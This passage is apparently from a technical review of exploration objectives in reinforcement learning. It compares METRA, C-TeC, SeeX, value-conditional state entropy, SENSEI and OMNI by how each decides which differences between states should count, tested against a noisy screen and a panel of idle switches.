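Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough during play for their speech to be analysed, those who more often mentioned goals, such as needing meat or wanting to get to a tree, also unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). How often they asked questions made no difference. An earlier workshop version of the study, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues, 2023), also reported a strong correlation between children's spoken goals and empowerment. Ten children is a very small sample, and Lidayan and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that some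 children explored with particular purposes in mind even though nobody had given them a task.

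## Ways of telling the objective which differences count

Researchers have tried four general criteria for deciding which differences between states should count. A difference might count because it takes a long time to get from one to the other, because the agent can bring it about, because it affects a task reward, or because people would find it interesting. (The correction for known sensor noise by Zamboni and colleagues isn't on this list, since it needs a designer who already knows what is noise.)

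Only one of the methods below still maximizes state entropy. The others use a different reward, based on a criterion for which differences count, so their results are evidence more about that criterion than about entropy.

Two earlier examples can serve as a test for all the methods below. In the first, one of 100 rooms has a screen that shows one of 1,000 random images at each step. In the second, an agent in a building with 10,000 locations can flip twenty switches that control nothing. Neither the images nor the switch positions matter to someone who wants the building explored, but the agent controls only the switches. Nobody seems to have tried these methods on switches like these, so the claims about the switches below are deductions from how the methods work.

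### How long it takes to get there

The ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has a state of 29 numbers, most of them joint angles and speeds. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that an agent that tries to cover all such states can keep finding new joint angles forever without exploring its surroundings. Their method instead covers a much smaller space in which distance depends on travel time.

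At the start of each episode, the program draws a random direction z. An encoder φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, such as two, and the agent earns a reward for moving these numbers in the direction z. The encoder and the policy train together on the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top} z\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert \le 1$$

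where the constraint applies to every pair of states one step apart. It keeps the encoder from raising the score just by stretching its features, which would otherwise be easy. Two states that are k steps apart can differ by at most k in the features. The sum depends only on the first and last states, because everything in between cancels. An agent that cycles through a hundred leg positions and ends up where it started therefore earns nothing.

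Two numbers cannot represent everything about the ant, so training favours the kind of variation that takes the agent furthest. A leg can move between any two positions in a few steps, but crossing the floor takes many. In experiments with the ant, and with a humanoid robot observed only through a camera, the two numbers came to represent position on the floor. Park and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear version of the method is equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. The method measures variation in steps, so a flickering screen adds very little.

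The researchers measured coverage by counting the 1 × 1 squares of floor that the robot entered at any time during training. Over eight runs per method, METRA covered more of the ant's floor than the pure exploration methods, including APT, which did not fully explore it. This is good evidence that seeking varied joint positions can reduce travel, but the comparison also favours METRA, because it counts only floor squares and the researchers had given the ant's encoder two dimensions, the same number as the floor. In the camera-based walking tasks, they coloured the floor so that the robot could tell where it was. The pure exploration methods also did reasonably well in a simulated kitchen, where the measure was how many of six tasks, such as opening the microwave, the agent completed.

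The noisy screen earns no reward under METRA, for two reasons. Any image can follow any other, so all 1,000 are within one step of each other. The agent also can't make the images depend on z, and since z averages zero, features that don't depend on it add nothing to the expected reward. The second reason also applies to slow variation, such as a film that plays by itself. The film may take 1,000 steps from beginning to end, but the agent can't run it forwards for one z and backwards for another.

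METRA favours the switches less than state entropy does, but it doesn't rule them out. If the building is a 100 × 100 grid, its opposite corners are 198 steps apart, while opposite settings of the panel are 20 flips apart. State entropy favoured the panel because it has over a million settings, but METRA depends on how far apart the settings are, so a two-number encoder should represent location. With 300 switches, it should represent the switches instead. Even with the original panel, a third number might represent the switches, since the first two would already represent location and the switches would be the main variation left.

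METRA therefore rewards the agent for reaching states that are many steps away, whether or not those states are useful. Suppose a workshop has thirty tools, all within ten steps of the door, and the bare corridor outside is 1,000 cells long. If the encoder has only one feature, it will represent position in the corridor, and the agent will learn to run to either end. Running is arguably a useful skill in itself, and METRA's skills did help with later tasks. But those tasks mostly involved reaching distant goals or jumping hurdles, where running is most of what the agent needs.

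Like the dynamics-based similarity of Guo and colleagues, METRA can miss important changes that take only one step, such as breaking a vase. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their distance between two states takes the shorter of the two directions, so an irreversible change made in one step counts as at most one step away. A distance that can differ by direction would help, but they leave that for future work.

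### Futures that are hard to predict

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, use time in another way. Their method, C-TeC, trains one encoder for the current state and action and another for later states. Training pulls together the features of a state-action pair and a later state from the same run, and pushes apart pairs from unrelated moments. The reward is the distance between the two sets of features, so the agent earns more where its present situation says little about its future. If the encoders learned perfectly, the average reward would be

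$$H(S_f \mid s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_f)\big]$$

where S_f is the state at a randomly chosen later step (sooner steps are more likely) and p(s_f) is how common that state is as a future state in the stored runs. The first term rewards an uncertain future, and the second penalizes a future in unfamiliar states.

The noisy screen's effects on the two terms cancel out. For future time spent in front of it, the random images raise the first term by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats and lower the second by the same amount, because each image is only a thousandth as common as the room. Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in a 256 × 256 grid with a region of randomly changing colours, and the agent still covered the whole grid. The test supports their argument, but they compared the agent's coverage only with the maximum possible, so the result doesn't show how much the same region would have distracted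 an agent trained on state entropy.

The switches do not cancel. If the stored runs contain all 2²⁰ settings equally often, an agent that leaves the panel alone makes the panel's future setting completely predictable, which lowers the ideal reward by 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats. The agent can avoid most of this loss by flipping switches at random. Lasting variation that the agent triggers, like the recoloured floors in *CIG*, has the same effect.

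The formula also reaches its maximum value, 0, when an agent has only ever been in one state, because its future is then certain and entirely familiar, which makes both terms 0. Mohamed and colleagues write that such solutions do not occur in practice and that random behaviour early in training helps to prevent them. They also found that the method explored poorly when one network replaced the two separate encoders. The formula therefore explains only part of C-TeC's success, some of which depends on imperfections in the learned features.

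C-TeC covered more than APT in all three robot environments (two mazes and a task of moving a cube between bins). The humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over the wall, which agents trained with the other rewards did not learn to do. The ant visited about 1,100 different positions in 30 million steps and about 2,500 in 500 million.

C-TeC may handle empty journeys better than rewards for temporal distance. In a small example by Mohamed and colleagues, an agent chooses between two branches with the same layout. On one it advances at every step, while on the other it gets stuck 90% of the time. ETD, a reward for temporal distance from states stored earlier in the episode, favours the sticky branch, where the next state takes about ten times as long to reach. C-TeC favours the fast one. But the fast branch ends in a state where the agent then stays, so even here C-TeC's preference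 is not exactly a preference for wide exploration. (METRA counts the minimum number of steps, so stickiness alone wouldn't attract it.)

### What the agent can influence

A robot in a library should pay attention to the books and ignore the people walking past. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Separated World Model for Exploration in Visually Distracted Environments*, separate the two by asking what depends on the robot's actions. Their method, SeeX, assumes that the state has two parts that change independently:

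$$P(s_+',\,s_-' \mid s_+,\,s_-,\,a) = P(s_+' \mid s_+,\,a)\;P(s_-' \mid s_-)$$

The part s₊ responds to the action a, and s₋ changes independently of it. The world model has a branch for each part. Each branch produces an image and a mask, and the masks determine how the two images combine to reconstruct the camera image. An additional term trains the s₋ branch to reconstruct the whole camera image by itself, which encourages it to model everything that can be explained without the robot's actions. The exploration reward is the disagreement among five predictors of the next features, calculated only for s₊. The policy also receives only s₊.

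The experiments used simulated robots with videos of traffic in the background. The table shows a two-legged walker's average scores over four tasks, after it explored without rewards and then briefly trained on each task. A score of 1 is the level of an expert trained without distractions.

| Method | Traffic videos, as in training | Other videos |
|---|---|---|
| SeeX | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Plan2Explore (disagreement, one world model) | 0.69 | 0.58 |
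| APT (state entropy) | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Plan2Explore is the most informative comparison because it also uses disagreement as its reward. In another test, removing the separation from SeeX lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.65 for the walker and from 0.49 to 0.15 for a four-legged robot. However, the separated model also helps with learning tasks later, so the gains from separation can't all be due to better exploration.

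The models' measured uncertainty suggests that the separation itself works. For a walker acting at random, uncertainty was 0.04 in the robot branch and 0.64 in the video branch, compared with 0.31 in Plan2Explore's single model. Traffic in the video probably accounts for most of what a single model fails to predict here.

An entropy reward calculated only over s₊ would exclude a screen that the model had correctly assigned to s₋. But the videos in these experiments played behind the robot wherever it went. Variation that is equal everywhere doesn't change which policy has the highest exact entropy, though it can ruin an estimate based on distances. A screen in one room is harder to separate, because the robot's actions determine whether it is in view. The model would have to treat the images as continuing to play while the robot is elsewhere, and Huang and colleagues did not test this.

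The idle switches are as controllable as the robot's own legs, so they belong to s₊, and an entropy reward over s₊ would count them exactly as before. SeeX's own reward would fade once its predictors had learned how the switches work, but this is because SeeX rewards disagreement instead of entropy, not because of the separation.

Huang and colleagues are explicit about these limits. They sort distractions by whether they matter to the task and whether they depend on actions, and they handle only those that do neither. They leave distractions that depend on actions but don't matter, such as the switches, to future work. The criterion can also exclude things that matter but don't depend on actions. For example, a delivery robot can't influence a traffic light, so the light belongs to s₋, and the robot gets no exploration reward for finding out what happens at a red one. They suggest giving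 the policy some of s₋ in such cases, but someone has to choose which parts.

### What bears on reward

Once an agent has a task, its estimates of future reward can help organize exploration. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a problem with adding state entropy to a task reward. Suppose an agent has to get through a narrow gap to reach its goal. Once it has found the way, its visits often crowd into the few valuable states near the gap, so the entropy reward pushes it back to the wide area it came from.

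Their solution is to measure evenness separately among states with similar value, where the value V of a state is the task reward that the agent expects from there on:

$$H(S\mid V) = \sum_v p(v)\,H(S\mid V=v)$$

The practical reward for a visited state s with value v uses nearest neighbours:

$$r = \frac{\psi(n_v+1)}{d} + \ln\Big(2\max\big(\lVert s-s_k\rVert,\; |v-v_k|\big)\Big)$$

Here s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour and v_k its value, d is the number of features, ψ is the digamma function from the entropy estimator, and n_v is the number of sampled states whose values are closer to v than v_k is. The distance between two states is the larger of their distances in features and in value, so a state with a very different value is unlikely to be among the nearest neighbours. The agent receives this reward, scaled down, in addition to the task reward.

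In a grid world with a gap in a wall of lava, agents with this reward succeeded in 88.8% of attempts after 100,000 steps, compared with 13.9% for agents with a plain state-entropy reward. Making the plain reward ten times larger or smaller did not solve the problem in a similar environment. In one robot task, opening a door, the success rate after 100,000 steps was 85% with the new reward and 0% for the same learner without an exploration reward.

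These are large improvements, but the method does not remove meaningless variation. If the values are exact, each state has one value, so the chain rule gives

$$H(S\mid V) = H(S) - H(V)$$

Conditioning on value therefore removes only the entropy that comes from visiting states with different values. Suppose the agent has found the key, and each of the 100 rooms now has a different value depending on its distance from the key. An even tour of the rooms then keeps only the 0.07 nats that come from the images, while an agent that stands at the screen forever keeps all 6.91 nats, because every image has the same value. The idle switches also keep their full entropy, because all their settings have the same value. The task reward has to draw the agent away from these distractions.

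A designer could do the opposite and merge states with equal value, which leaves H(V) as the objective. The images and switch settings would then add nothing. But two rooms equally far from the key would also count as one, and before the agent finds any reward, all values are the same and H(V) is 0 whatever it does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limit, since it is identical to ordinary state-entropy exploration until the first reward. Reward can indicate which differences count only after somebody has specified a task and the agent has made some progress on it.

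### What people would find interesting

Large pretrained models offer a criterion without a task, because they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and images. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, use one in five steps:

1. An agent trained with Plan2Explore collects images of the environment.
2. GPT-4 looks at pairs of these images and picks the more interesting one, or neither.
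3. A small network learns to give each image a score that agrees with those choices.
4. A new agent's world model learns to predict the score.
5. The agent explores with a reward that adds the predicted score to the disagreement among several predictors. Disagreement gets more weight once the score is above a threshold.

The last step makes the agent go somewhere interesting first and then try new things there. In two small dungeon games, SENSEI's agents picked up keys and opened locked doors or chests more often than Plan2Explore's. At a simulated desk with drawers, blocks and buttons, SENSEI's agents handled most objects more often, while Plan2Explore's mostly stretched the arm. A version of SENSEI that used GPT-4's description of the desk did about as well as one that used the researchers' description.

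With the interest score alone, the agent often took the key to the chest and stayed there without opening it, because GPT-4 rated being at the chest with a key as interesting and opening the chest would have ended the episode. A model's judgement can therefore be a superstimulus, like a noisy screen, so Sancaktar and colleagues combine it with disagreement.

Whether the noisy screen attracts such an agent depends on what it shows. GPT-4 would probably find random dots boring, but it might prefer pictures of keys and treasure chests to a plain room, and the score depends only on the current image. The switches are a harder case because a picture of the panel doesn't show that they control nothing. The researchers also counted buttons among the objects that an agent at the desk ought to handle. Disagreement would fade as the agent learned how the switches move, but the panel could still look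 interesting after ten thousand flips.

The agent also inherits the judge's errors. Sancaktar and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgements got worse when objects blocked the view, so they added a second camera angle. The method also partly reinforces trends in the first round of images, and GPT-4 can't rate something that no image contains. A comparison with an ideal judge suggested that better models would improve exploration. Even then, what people find interesting in a picture may not be what a robot needs to learn, such as which parts of a floor are slippery.

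In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) apply human interest to tasks instead of images. They argue that every hand-made formula for interest fails once an agent optimizes it, because the agent finds trivial ways to score well. Their example, an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns, closely resembles the idle switches.

OMNI first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model classifies the others as interesting or boring to learn. OMNI divides the probability of practising a boring task by 1,000.

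In a version of Crafter without the survival part, the agent could choose among 15 tasks from the original game, 90 repetitions such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks on which it always failed. The table shows how many tasks it learned to complete at least 20% of the time:

| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned | Of the 15 original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By change in success rate | 55 | 9 |
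| By change in success rate and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring repetitions, although it rarely practised them. Skills from the interesting tasks probably carried over. The language model did almost as well as a perfect judge, but the researchers had defined in advance what was boring. The result shows that the model's judgements match the common view that repetition is dull, but the experiment didn't test less obvious judgements.

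OMNI seems able to handle both test cases. An agent can't learn to make a particular random image appear, so its success rate on that task would not improve. It can learn to set the panel to the 500th pattern, but that task is a near copy of earlier ones, like collecting a seventh piece of wood. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor, generates new tasks and the code for their environments. It uses a model to compare each new task directly with the most similar ones in an archive and decide whether it is interestingly new.

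OMNI's agent also has less incentive than SENSEI's to exploit its judge's mistakes. It earns rewards for completing tasks, so it has no incentive to find situations that merely look interesting. But someone has to be able to describe the tasks in words or code and check whether the agent has completed them. State entropy was attractive because it needed no such descriptions. OMNI loses that advantage, and it also leaves out anything nobody thought to describe.

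### Choosing a filter before the task

One could object to all these criteria because nobody knows the task during exploration. If a filter treats two states as the same, an agent has no reason to visit both, but a later task may depend on the difference. Somebody may want a catalogue of the images on the screen. An electrician may later connect the twenty switches to the lights, and an agent that had practised with the panel would then be better prepared. On this view, the agent should keep every difference.

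This is a serious objection to any filter meant to suit every task, but keeping every difference isn't neutral either. The agent then spends the most time on whatever its sensors happen to record in the most detail, and it doesn't have time to try everything.

The objection is a better argument for using a filter most of the time than for having none. Suppose the agent in the building with the screen follows a filtered objective, and so visits the 100 rooms evenly, except that in one episode out of ten it maximizes the unfiltered state entropy. With independent looks, as before, the expected numbers are:

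| Objective | Looks to find a key in a given plain room | Looks to see one particular image |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | 100 | 100,000 |
| One episode in ten unfiltered | 110 | 10,000 |
| Unfiltered only | 1,099 | 1,099 |

The agent takes 10% longer to find the key but finds a particular image ten times as fast. The right proportion depends on how much the designer trusts the filter. Storing complete observations also helps, because the filter then affects only where the agent goes, and a later task can still use details that earned no reward at the time.

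Filters could be combined, with a controllability filter removing the screen and a judge of interest then removing most of the switch patterns. But the combination would also remove the traffic light and everything that the judge wrongly considers dull.

| Method | What makes a difference count | Noisy screen | Twenty idle switches | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METRA | It takes many steps to cross | Earns nothing | Lose to a large building, but not to a small room | Important changes that take few steps |
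| C-TeC | The present doesn't predict it | Cancels out | Still rewarded if stored runs contain many settings | States that are rare in the stored runs |
| Separated world model | The agent's actions affect it | Removed if the model separates it correctly | Kept in full | Traffic lights, weather, other people |
| Value-conditional entropy | It separates states of similar value | Kept in full | Kept in full | Evenness across states of different value |
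| SENSEI | GPT-4 finds the image interesting, or predictions disagree | Depends on the images | May stay attractive | Things that look dull or are out of view |
| OMNI | A language model finds the task worth learning | No learnable task | Mostly filtered out as repetition | Tasks that nobody has described |
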